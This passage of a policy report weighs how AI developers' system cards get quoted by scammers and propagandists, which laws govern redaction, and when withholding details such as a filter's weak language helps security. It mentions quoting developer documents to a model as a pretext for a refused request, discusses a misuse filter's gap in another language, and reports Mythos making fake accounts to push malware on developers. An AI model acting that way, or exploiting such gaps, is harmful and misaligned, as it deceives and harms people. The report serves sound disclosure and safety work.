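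The same lure works for products that nobody considers dangerous, as long as they are famous and access is scarce. ABP Live's *Got A GTA 6 Early Access Email?* describes scammers who told video game fans that they had been handpicked to test *Grand Theft Auto VI* before its release, then tried to steal their passwords and bank details. Fake Claude products unrelated to a withheld model are also common. Sophos' *Donuts and Beagles* examines an imitation of Anthropic's website that installed a backdoor on visitors' computers. TechRadar's *Experts warn this fake Claude install guide* describes criminals who placed malicious instructions on a genuine Claude sharing page and paid Google to advertise it. The instructions looked official because they were on Anthropic's own site.

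These criminals seem to use news about a developer mostly as a new theme for their lures. Trend Micro found that one group had been using AI-themed lures since at least February 2026, cycling through fake tools. When the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, leaked on 31 March, the group used the leak as its next lure.

Sites have therefore used a product's name to offer fake access, but BforeAI describes none that quoted Anthropic's system card. The closest were the fake scanners, whose descriptions of AI-driven vulnerability discovery resembled what Anthropic had announced. These sites are a close analogy for ones that would quote the card, since quoting it would be a small further step. Removing the figure from Passage A would probably not stop sites like these, because they need only the announcement that a powerful model exists and is not for sale.

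A real security failure can make an offer of illicit access more convincing. Fortune (2026) reported in April that unauthorized people had been using Mythos. Botcrawl adds that they reportedly got in through an outside supplier, and that Anthropic had found no evidence of a breach in its own systems. A security chief interviewed by Fortune concluded that if a group from an online forum could get in, China must have done so already. This was a guess, but anyone selling "leaked" access could cite it alongside Anthropic's confirmation that it was investigating.

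### Propaganda and recruitment

A state broadcaster could report Passage A as an American company's admission that it has built a machine for attacking networks. The report would omit the practice targets and all the card's information about safeguards, so its audience would think the company sells a weapon to anyone who pays. The broadcaster could also quote Passage D as proof of hypocrisy, since the company appears to call the weapon low-risk.

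A recruiter for a criminal or extremist group would want to use the same passage as encouragement. He might tell a hesitant recruit that a few people with this model can now do the work of a trained team. To be persuasive, he would have to leave out the 28 failures and the safeguards that customers face, and the recruit would be the one caught attempting the attack.

This report argues, without direct evidence, that state media quote laboratories' admissions in this way. Google found people in China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia using Gemini to help produce propaganda and political satire, but that finding concerns how they made the material, not whether they quoted risk disclosures. Quotation should be easier to detect than most other kinds of misuse, because propagandists want an audience. An investigator could search broadcasters' archives for the names of developers and models, then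 compare each quotation with the original document.

Criminal forums offer a partial analogy for recruitment. Sophos found that a forum administrator had posted about an attacker who used Claude to help steal data from Mexican government networks. His position gave the story credibility, and other members responded by discussing AI themselves. Sophos also noticed more offers in 2026 to hire or work with specialists who could use AI on behalf of other criminals, including offers from people who regularly recruited for such roles. Sophos doesn't connect the two developments or trace the administrator's story to a developer's report. Still, the episode suggests that an account of successful misuse, such as the fraudster's story in Passage E, could interest people who have no use for its technical details.

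### Calling a harmful service safe

A criminal can use Passage D to reassure people. Suppose a reseller offers the invented model through a service that gets around its filter. When a customer or payment company asks about the business, he replies that the developer itself judges the risk of misuse to be low. But the developer assessed a particular version at a particular time, with its safeguards in place. The reseller has removed those safeguards, so the judgement does not apply to his service. Payment companies and officials may be easier to deceive than customers, because they rarely see the service in use.

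Quotations can also omit the date. Anyone who still repeats Anthropic's original February rating of "very low" is quoting a real document that Anthropic has since corrected.

Criminal services already reassure their customers falsely, though usually in their own words. Xanthorox was advertised as privacy preserving while it relied on outside companies' models. Criminals also borrow developers' safety language. BforeAI found a site that appeared to impersonate Anthropic and used phrases such as "Building AI You Can Trust" to seem authoritative. The site is a fair analogy for how Passage D might win a customer's trust, but a slogan contains no claim about the level of risk. The claim that anyone has used a developer's risk rating to satisfy a platform or an official rests only on argument.

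Malicious actors can also quote a developer's documents to a model as a pretext for a request that it should refuse.

### When a critic quotes the same line

Suppose a newspaper prints the headline "Company calls risk 'low' for AI that attacks networks", which combines Passages A and D and embarrasses the developer. A propagandist could publish the same words. The headline misleads readers equally in both places, because it omits that the attacks were exercises with the safeguards off. But the newspaper names the document, explains the tests in the article and will usually correct an error, while the propagandist depends on his audience not checking. The developer can therefore ask the newspaper for a correction, but has to answer the propagandist in public.

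Real headlines can come close to this line. The headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, continues "releases it anyway because it took 'years of research and big bets'". It is fair to contrast a company's warning with its decision to release the model, and readers can see that the warning came from OpenAI. But the headline leaves out the protections OpenAI announced with the model, and the word "because" presents the quoted words as the motive for the release. If OpenAI used those words only to describe how it built the model, the headline is wrong about the motive, and OpenAI could reasonably ask for a change.

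The summary of *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Mythos telling the person who ran a software project, "I don't think your warning is fair". It attributes the account to Anthropic and AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. The line is alarming, but so is the incident, and readers know whose account it is. An extortionist could copy the same line into a threat to support a claim about an attack that never happened.

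Critics sometimes use a company's own disclosure to argue that the danger is smaller than the company claims. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* complains that only seven of the 244 pages in the Mythos system card support the claim that the model is too dangerous to release. It lists technical terms that those pages do not contain and objects that they offer no baseline for comparison. The missing terms are weak evidence, since a document could describe a good comparison without using them. But the objection about baselines is serious, and anyone can check it against the card. Such criticism also makes the card less useful to sellers of criminal tools, who need buyers to believe the developer's claims.

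Anthropic's account of an espionage campaign that used its model met similar objections. The Stack quotes a security consultant who called the report "90% Flex 10% Value" and complained that it did not include a single "indicator of compromise", a technical trace that would help other organisations detect the same attackers. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, a competitor, told a US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture", or rules that favour their own company, were manipulating him. LeCun was giving an opinion about Anthropic's motives, which the company could hardly disprove by citing the report, but he did not misstate what the report contained.

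Readers can also be misled unintentionally. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport describes speaking to people who had been frightened by a newspaper column on the model. They tended to think that finding and exploiting software flaws was a new ability that had emerged unexpectedly in Mythos. Newport points out that researchers had worried about this use of language models for years, and that IBM researchers had published a study of it using GPT-4 in 2024. A developer should correct such a mistake as promptly as a deliberate deception, since readers are equally misinformed, but has no reason to treat the columnist as an attacker.

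Companies can make the opposite error and treat hostility as evidence of bad intent. Under a heading about "negative influencing", BforeAI's report on scam domains includes a site that collected accounts of people Anthropic had banned. The report explains how criminals could use such a site to harvest personal details or sell fake appeals, but describes no one doing so. On that evidence, the site could equally have been a place for frustrated customers to complain. A developer asking a hosting company to remove it would need to show that its operators were deceiving visitors, for instance by charging them for appeals the operators could not make.

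The same standard applies to the developer's own staff. If a salesperson at the invented company quotes Passage D to a hospital that plans to run the model without the misuse filter, the hospital is misled as badly as the reseller's customer. The hospital also has more reason to believe the quotation, because it comes from the company that wrote the passage.

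## What must be published and what may be withheld

Before cutting Passage B or C from the invented draft, the reviewer has to check whether anyone is entitled to see it. In the United States, some state laws set the minimum that developers must publish. In the European Union, a code of practice sets a similar minimum for the companies that sign it. Developers also make their own promises about what they will publish. These rules and promises mostly call for summaries, and most let a developer remove dangerous details. They differ on whether the developer must disclose the removals and on who can see the full text.

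### California's SB 53

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. It has been in force since January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later training counts towards the total. A frontier developer whose corporate group earned more than $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has additional duties.

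Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report no later than the release of a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses, any general restrictions and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also publish its safety framework, and its report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under the framework. A system card that contains all the required items counts as the report.

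Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if the model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The case of the banned fraudster in Passage E almost certainly falls outside this definition, so SB 53 does not require the developer to publish it. The network-attack exercises in Passage A fall within the definition if the developer uses them to judge whether its model could cause an attack on that scale.

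SB 53 allows a developer to make redactions that are "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reason for the redaction permits, and must keep the removed information for five years. On a plain reading, "necessary" means that a developer who could protect the public by removing one sentence may not remove the whole page. The clause gives nobody a routine right to read the removed information, though the attorney general, who alone can sue for penalties, could presumably ask for it in an investigation.

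A separate ban on "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it probably restricts authors more than the redaction clause does, although it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A true sentence can become misleading when the developer removes the sentence after it. Penalties reach $1 million per violation, but the penalty clause names only large frontier developers. Smaller ones have the same duty to explain their redactions but do not face these penalties.

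California's legislators exempted incident reports and assessments of internal use from the state's public records law because these documents might contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". The legislators named no case in which this had happened, so here too the danger of publication has been argued but not demonstrated.

### New York's RAISE Act

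New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the US law firm DWT, the governor signed the original bill in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would clarify it. The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* confirms that a system card can again serve as the transparency report.

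The redaction clause in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies California's almost word for word, including the grounds for redaction, the duty to describe each redaction and the five-year storage requirement. One properly written notice should therefore satisfy both states. The Act covers models developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in New York, so being based elsewhere does not exempt a developer. It does exempt academic research at the state's accredited colleges.

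California requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company "approaches" matters such as danger thresholds and protection against theft of the model, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" them. A framework written in general terms might therefore satisfy California's law but not New York's. The developer could still use the redaction clause to withhold details, but would have to identify and justify what it left out.

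New York's requirements can also expand without a new law. The responsible office, in the state's Department of Financial Services, may consider additional publication requirements if they would improve safety and transparency. DWT notes that California did not give its agency such broad powers. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

New York is preparing to enforce the Act. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the registration portal is open and that the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. It advises developers to keep an inventory of what they must publish, including their redaction decisions. This record is useful because the people who made a redaction may have left the company by the time an official asks about it.

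According to The Paypers, Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires independent audits. DWT warned in April 2026 that an executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and that California's and New York's could be prime targets. A challenge does not suspend a law by itself, so authors should assume that the California and New York laws both apply until a court or Congress intervenes.

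### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The code of practice is voluntary, but providers can use it to show that they comply with the Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* explains. The most relevant chapter here is the one on safety and security in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The European Commission says this chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

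The chapter treats disclosure to the regulator separately from disclosure to the public. The developer sends a full report on the model, covering the risk assessment, the evaluations behind it and the safeguards, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. The developer may redact only what national security law requires it to redact.

The developer has to publish only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary describes the results and safeguards at a high level. The developer may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would make its safeguards less effective. The chapter does not require it to mark or justify each omission in the summary.

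The code's transparency chapter, which applies to all providers, also relies on private disclosure. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, providers give their technical documentation to the AI Office on request, keep it for at least ten years after the model's release, and are encouraged but not obliged to publish it.

Californians will therefore know that a developer has removed something, but officials may not read what was removed. In the EU, an official can read the full report, but the public may not realise that the summary omits anything important. A developer subject to both sets of rules should send the full report to the AI Office and mark the cuts in the public version. Using the European summary unchanged in California would risk breaking the duty to describe redactions.

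### NIST's unfinished guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also written guidance on misuse. Its *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), or AI 800-1, is a second public draft from January 2025. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) describes the practices as voluntary and invited comments until 15 March 2025. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version, and the tracker in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* shows no step after the consultation closed.

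An author can borrow ideas from the AI 800-1 draft, but it doesn't require developers to publish anything or allow them to withhold what state law requires. An author who claims to follow AI 800-1 in a disclosure should mention that the guidance is a draft.

### What the companies promise

Anthropic has the most specific redaction rules of the three developers considered here. They apply to its risk reports and appear in section 3.5 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic promises to keep redactions to a minimum, both in the public version of a report and in the one that most employees see. Its reasons for redacting text "include but are not limited to" legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly, but warns that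 the justification will often be very general.

At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, so some of them can notice if the public version gives a false impression. The company's policy calls a report "significantly redacted" if someone who reads only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. For the most capable models, significant redaction triggers an outside review. The definition is a useful test for authors at companies without such a policy too.

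Anthropic's policy allows redactions for more reasons than California's SB 53 does. For example, the policy lets Anthropic redact an arrangement that a contract with a partner requires it to keep confidential, but SB 53 does not mention contracts. If the document also served as the transparency report under SB 53, Anthropic would need another ground, such as trade secrets. Redactions for privacy raise the same problem unless a privacy law requires them. Anthropic says it deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so its reviewers would have to check a redaction against both the policy and the law.

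Anthropic's earlier statements were less precise. In October 2024, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company summarised its commitment as publishing key information about its models, "not including sensitive details". The notice in its May 2025 safeguard report was more informative because it mentioned information that could help threat actors. But readers cannot tell from a general notice whether a particular gap protects the public or the business. The current promise to disclose each redaction is better, provided the justifications are specific enough to show which. Anthropic has revised the policy four times since it issued version 3.0 in February 2026, so authors should check which version applies.

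OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, the company committed to publishing the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations and its reasons for release when it makes a major deployment. For models at its "High" capability level or above, it also committed to publishing information about safeguards. OpenAI may redact or summarise these disclosures where necessary, for example to protect intellectual property or safety, but it did not promise to mark or explain each cut.

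Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) deals mainly with informing governments. If a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company aims to share information with the appropriate authorities, subject to confidentiality. The framework has no comparable rule for redacting public documents, so an author at the company would rely more on the state laws and the EU code.

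A company's policy can add to its legal duties but not remove them. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework. If that framework promises to explain every redaction, an unexplained redaction may be a violation even where the statute would otherwise have allowed it. This may tempt companies to promise less in their frameworks.

| Rule | Who is covered | What must be public | Grounds for removing text | Must the developer explain the cut? | What happens to the full text |
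|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Transparency report; large developers add their framework and summaries of risk assessments | Trade secrets, own cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Yes, as far as the reason for the cut permits | Developer keeps it for five years |
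| RAISE Act (New York, from 1 January 2027) | The same, if the model has a connection to New York | The same, with a more detailed framework | The same | The same | The same |
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Summary, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Effectiveness of safeguards, sensitive commercial information | No such duty for the public summary | AI Office receives it |
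| NIST AI 800-1 | Nobody; voluntary draft | Nothing compulsory | None set by law | No | No duty |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Anthropic | Risk report every three to six months | Legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety, privacy and others | Yes; aims to give a brief reason | At least 200 employees receive it |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | OpenAI | Test results and reasons for major releases | Intellectual property, safety and others | No promise to explain each cut | No specific promise |
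| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | Google DeepMind | No detailed rule on public reports | Confidentiality, proprietary and sensitive information | No promise | May go to governments in serious cases |

### Passage B: the testing method

Suppose the invented developer is a large frontier developer, has signed the EU code, and uses the 40 network-attack exercises in its assessment of catastrophic risk. SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of the assessment and its results, but not a method that outsiders could repeat, so it may withhold the tools and prompts in Passage B.

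It is less clear whether the developer has to announce the omission. SB 53 does not define a redaction. One could argue that a summary leaves things out by its nature, so a detail that never appeared in the public draft was not redacted. But here the passage is already in the draft, and the reviewer is deciding whether to remove it for safety reasons. Describing the cut is the safer reading, and costs the developer a couple of sentences:

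> "Our testers raised the score from 6 to 12 with purpose-built tools and prompts, and used the same ones on the previous model. We have removed the details because they could help people get similar results from other models and because they are commercially valuable to us."

The statement about the previous model must be true. If the previous model had no such help, comparing "12 of 40" with "5 of 40" exaggerates how much the new model has improved, and removing Passage B would hide the explanation. The prohibition on misleading statements also covers those that make a model look more dangerous, so the developer would have to disclose the difference in testing or drop the comparison.

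Under the EU code, the method belongs in the full report, because the AI Office could not otherwise tell whether 12 was close to the model's best. The public summary can omit it, but the developer might have to justify the omission on commercial grounds even if its main concern was safety. The code's safety ground covers omissions that protect the effectiveness of safeguards, and publishing the method would mainly endanger other companies' models without weakening the developer's own filter.

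### Passage C: the gap in the filter

SB 53 does not require a developer to publish a filter's detection rates, and "public safety" is a good reason to withhold them until the gap is closed. "Cybersecurity" fits less well, because the clause refers to the developer's own security and the filter protects other people.

The reviewer may not simply delete the 81% for the second language, however. If the filter is part of how the developer manages catastrophic risk, "the filter flagged 97% of test requests in English" gives a flattering picture of protection that is weaker elsewhere. Combining the results would not solve the problem. The filter flagged 954 of the 1,000 requests overall, so "95%" would be accurate, but it would conceal the weakness almost completely because English requests made up 900 of the total. A notice that avoids both mistakes could read:

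> "The filter flagged 97% of test requests in English. It is less effective in some other languages. We are withholding the names of those languages and their rates until we improve the filter, because they would show people which languages to try."

Attackers can still learn from this that another language is worth trying, but not which one. SB 53 also requires the developer to list the languages its model supports, so how much the notice hides depends on the length of that list. If it has forty languages, attackers have a lot of testing to do, and each blocked request may expose their accounts. If it has only two, they can identify the second language as surely as they could from Passage C. In that case the developer should replace the last two sentences with a less specific statement, such as "It is less effective for some kinds of request", or improve the filter before releasing the model.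 It cannot publish the report after releasing the model, because the law requires the report by the time of release.

In Europe, the AI Office would receive both figures. The code lets developers omit information that would weaken a safeguard. That permission fits Passage C well, and the developer would not have to disclose the omission in its public summary. But California would already require that disclosure, and there is little reason to give Europeans a less informative version.

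### Two reasons for one cut

An author can often justify the same cut on grounds of both public safety and trade secrecy. In Passage B, both reasons may be genuine, since attackers could use the method on another model and a competitor could use it to save weeks of work. California generally protects information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it, so a carefully guarded testing method could qualify. SB 53 accepts either reason and does not require the developer to choose between or rank them.

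A company can easily claim that it removed a passage for public safety when its reason was commercial, and readers cannot check. The reviewer can test the claim by asking whether the developer would still cut the passage if only its competitors could read it, and then if only attackers could. If the developer would willingly share the method with competitors in confidence so that they could test their own models, safety is probably the real reason. If it would refuse, the notice should mention the trade secret.

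The reviewer should also apply each reason to each sentence. Neither reason obviously covers how many hours the testers worked or whether they gave both models the same help. An author who removes all of Passage B also removes these facts, which help outsiders judge the result.

In Passage C, the trade-secret argument is weak, since a competitor would gain little from learning that another developer's filter does badly in one language. The developer may also want to hide the 81% figure because it is embarrassing, but none of these rules recognises embarrassment as a ground for redaction. The figures most useful to attackers are often the most embarrassing ones, so a safety justification can be correct and also spare the developer embarrassment. A developer that removed the figure only for safety can publish it once it has fixed the filter for everyone who uses the model.

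## Deciding whether publishing a detail helps attackers more than defenders

The law allows the invented developer to withhold much of Passages B and C, but the reviewer still has to decide whether withholding them would do any good. To decide, the reviewer needs to estimate marginal harm, the harm that publication adds to what would have happened without it. Marginal harm is often far smaller than the total harm people could do with the information, because some attackers would have found the information anyway. It can be negative if publication leads someone to fix a weakness sooner.

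### Four questions to ask

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing AI research does more to cause misuse than to prevent it. In their framework, the answer depends on whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, whether defenders can act on it, and how easily someone can fix the weakness and spread the fix.

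By design, the four questions leave out benefits unrelated to security, such as letting outsiders hold a laboratory to account. Accountability is the main benefit of a system card, so the questions settle only part of the decision. A reviewer may conclude that a passage helps attackers slightly more than defenders and still publish it because customers need the information.

Publishing a detail helps attackers less if they can discover it themselves or learn it from each other. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that developers should not also justify publishing by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing or that earlier work has already revealed most of it. If every group reasoned this way, they would all publish, so each should ask what decision it would want the whole field to make. This rule seems too strict for a fact that anyone can look up in a minute, since withholding it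 protects nobody. But *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, an article about biological research, argues for care even then, because each citation of a dangerous detail makes it a little easier to find and these small increases add up. The fact that scattered details are already public is therefore a weak reason to publish a passage that gathers them in one place.

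Publication makes the most difference to people who can apply the knowledge but could not have produced it. Shevlane and Dafoe place them in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, and who falls in that zone depends on the form of the disclosure. A ready-made tool helps people with little skill, while a scientific insight mainly helps experts who had almost reached it themselves. A general description of the testers' approach in Passage B would help skilled engineers, but including their scripts would help many more people.

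The number and skill of likely attackers also matter. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that when attackers are few and sophisticated, an author can share an easily discovered fact widely, because the attackers probably already know it. When attackers are many and unsophisticated, publicising the same fact can be risky, because it removes an obstacle that would have stopped many of them. Ordinary fraudsters, the most likely users of Passage C, are numerous and mostly not very skilled.

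Defenders gain from a passage only if they learn something new from it that they can act on. The signals in Passage E would be new and useful to a bank, but a network administrator would already know the content of Passage A. Only the company can change the filter in Passage C, and the people who can change it have already seen the figure. Customers who offer the model in the second language could add their own checks, so Passage C has some defensive value, but less than its author might assume.

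### Why software's habits may not suit AI

People who find software flaws usually publish them, at least after giving the vendor time to prepare a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe think this practice is reasonable for software. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates spread it. New flaws also keep appearing and are fairly easy to find, so an attacker may well have the information already.

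Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. By his own account, the only simple and fully effective remedy was to replace the whole system. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, and Shevlane and Dafoe think the two professions disagreed because they had different assumptions about how easily people can fix vulnerabilities. Their extreme example is research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s. Publishing it would have helped countries like India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities, but it would not have helped anyone build better bunkers.

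AI researchers have cited software security practices to argue both for and against withholding models. In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of its text generator GPT-2 for several months, calling this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that withholding the model was futile. One of them objected to the length of the delay, saying that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing. Salesforce's chief scientist also cited security research when he defended the immediate release of his team's model.

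Shevlane and Dafoe reply that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which nobody can patch. Criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and which nobody wants to abolish. Software that detects artificial speech would help only if someone ran it on ordinary calls, which would involve surveillance, heavy computation and false alarms. Attackers can also adapt to detectors. The researchers behind Grover, a generator of fake news articles, found that when they discarded the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe add that the defenders are often large technology companies, which are well placed to make the same discoveries themselves. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in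 a significant fraction of cases.

Their examples were downloadable models, so the argument applies to some parts of a system card more than others. It fits Passage E best, because fraud exploits people's trust, which a bank can't fix with a software update. It fits Passage B if the method works on downloadable models. It hardly fits Passage C, since the developer can repair a filter on its own servers for everyone at once. If the developer also offered the model for download, Passage C would be more like the master keys.

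### The case for openness

Advocates of openness argue that secrecy is weak protection, that outsiders find errors, and that publicity speeds repair.

Withholding a detail does least to stop skilled attackers, who can test a filter themselves. But Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a disclosure by its most capable readers when many others have less talent and computing power. The Brown students showed only that people trained in the field could rebuild GPT-2. Secrecy also works badly once a detail is public. Lewis and colleagues note that arguing publicly over whether information should have been released draws attention to it and tells attackers which methods experts fear. Deleting the 81% figure from a card after publication would invite readers to compare the two versions, so the reviewer's decision is much more useful before release.

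There is good evidence that outsiders find errors. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) counted 7,237 outside people and teams credited with finding at least one software flaw published in 2024. In one case from biology, secrecy delayed the correction of a mistake and made a danger harder to assess. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and withheld its genetic sequence because no treatment existed. According to Lewis and colleagues, this limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received the bacteria, their results contradicted the original findings on both the sequence and the antitoxins.

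An outsider could find a smaller problem in Passage C. The developer tested only 100 requests in the second language, so the filter's true detection rate could easily be anywhere from the low seventies to the high eighties percent. Readers need the number of tests to notice this, but not the name of the language.

The best-known evidence that publicizing software flaws speeds their repair is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, by Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010). The study used records from CERT, which coordinates the handling of software flaws, and the security website SecurityFocus. At any given moment, a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch if the flaw was public. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source vendors were quicker than others. A second data set gave consistent results.

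A blogger who reanalysed the published data, which cover 2001 to 2003, concluded that vendors took 35% longer to fix privately reported flaws than public ones, after allowing for severity and other factors (Shape of Code, *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?*, 2016). In the raw figures, vendors fixed the privately reported flaws sooner. The blogger suggests that this was because people tended to report the most serious flaws privately and vendors dealt with those first.

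That conclusion looks like a misreading. In the kind of statistical model he used, a positive coefficient means that the patch arrives sooner. Open-source vendors have a positive coefficient in his results, in line with Arora and colleagues' finding that they were quicker. On his own averaging, the coefficient for private reports is also positive, which implies that vendors fixed privately reported flaws faster, as in the raw figures. He calls the model's fit very poor, so his result doesn't refute a study that checked its results on a second source. But it does show that the answer depends on how researchers separate the effect of publicity from the effect of severity.

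Newer data can't show how repair after a private report compares with repair after publication. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, examined public records on 3,758 flaws that attackers had exploited, and none of the records gave the date on which the vendor learned of the flaw. Where the first recorded patch came after disclosure, the median wait was 13.3 days.

Disclosing a flaw doesn't guarantee a quick fix. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites an earlier study of 3,094 flaws, of which 26.4% had no patch 30 days after disclosure. It also cites a study of Python packages in which developers fixed about 41% of flaws only after disclosure, with a median delay of two months. Even a prompt patch protects only the people who install it. In *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026), a study of critical flaws,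 the median time to remediation was 1,668 days (over four and a half years), although vendors had become quicker to disclose.

### The case for restraint

Advocates of restraint argue that publication is irreversible, that some harms are extreme, and that some weaknesses have no fix.

A developer can publish a withheld detail later, but it cannot take back one it has already published. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* points out that a single well-meaning scientist can permanently release a dangerous technique. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* illustrates the same problem with a hypothetical example in which a group of scientists accidentally creates an HIV variant that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details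 soon become widely known.

If several developers independently discovered the elicitation method in Passage B and each decided alone whether to publish it, the developer least worried about it would in effect decide for all of them. A reviewer who learns that informed colleagues at other companies have withheld a method should treat their choice as evidence that it is dangerous, even if the reviewer's own estimate of the danger is lower.

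Irreversibility matters more the longer the information stays useful. Passage C loses its value to attackers when the developer repairs the filter, so publishing it early does harm for a few weeks or months. Passage B could stay useful for years and even become more dangerous. Lewis and colleagues advise authors to judge information by likely future conditions as well as present ones. A method that doubles a mediocre model's score may do little harm now, but people may later apply it to a much stronger model that they can download.

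A weakness that has no fix is not always best kept secret, because people may be able to protect themselves in another way. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that they had genetically altered mousepox, a relative of smallpox, and that the altered virus killed vaccinated mice. Some critics thought they should not have published. Other experts thought the paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone would not be enough and prompted work on drugs against smallpox. The reviewer should therefore ask whether anyone could reduce the harm in any way.

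Extreme harms raise a different difficulty, which is easier to see after working through an ordinary case.

### Passage C in numbers

An example with invented numbers makes the four questions easier to weigh. Without publication, people who found the gap in the filter by testing or heard about it from others make 140 attempts a month to exploit it. Publication raises this to 200. Either way, 19% of attempts succeed, the same share that the filter missed in the developer's own test. The total number of successes is the monthly attempts times the months until the repair times 0.19.

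| What the developer does | Attempts a month | Months until the repair | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes nothing and repairs the filter in 3 months | 140 | 3 | 80 |
| Publishes at once and repairs it in 1 month | 200 | 1 | 38 |
| Publishes at once but still takes 3 months | 200 | 3 | 114 |
| Tells its engineers privately, repairs it in 1 month, then publishes | 140 | 1 | 27 |

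If the developer stays silent, people make 420 attempts in the three months before the repair. If it publishes immediately, they make 200 a month and reach 420 in 2.1 months, so publishing reduces successes only if the repair then takes less than 2.1 months. Compared with silence, publishing prevents 42 successes if it brings the repair forward to one month, and adds 34 if the repair still takes three. If the developer expects publicity to shorten the repair only to two and a half months, it should not publish yet.

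The break-even point depends on the ratio of attempts with and without publication, not on the 19%, which applies to every option. With 140 attempts a month under silence and 200 after publication, publicity has to shorten the repair time by at least 30%. If publication tripled the attempts to 420 a month, even a repair within one month would only match the 80 successes under silence. If hardly anyone would have found the gap otherwise, and publication raised the attempts from 20 a month to 200, the developer would have to finish the repair in about nine days. The answer therefore depends heavily on Shevlane and Dafoe's question about whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, and the reviewer will rarely know the true figures. Logs of blocked requests in the second language would give a rough idea of the current number of attempts. The number after publication has to be a guess, so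 it helps to try a high and a low one.

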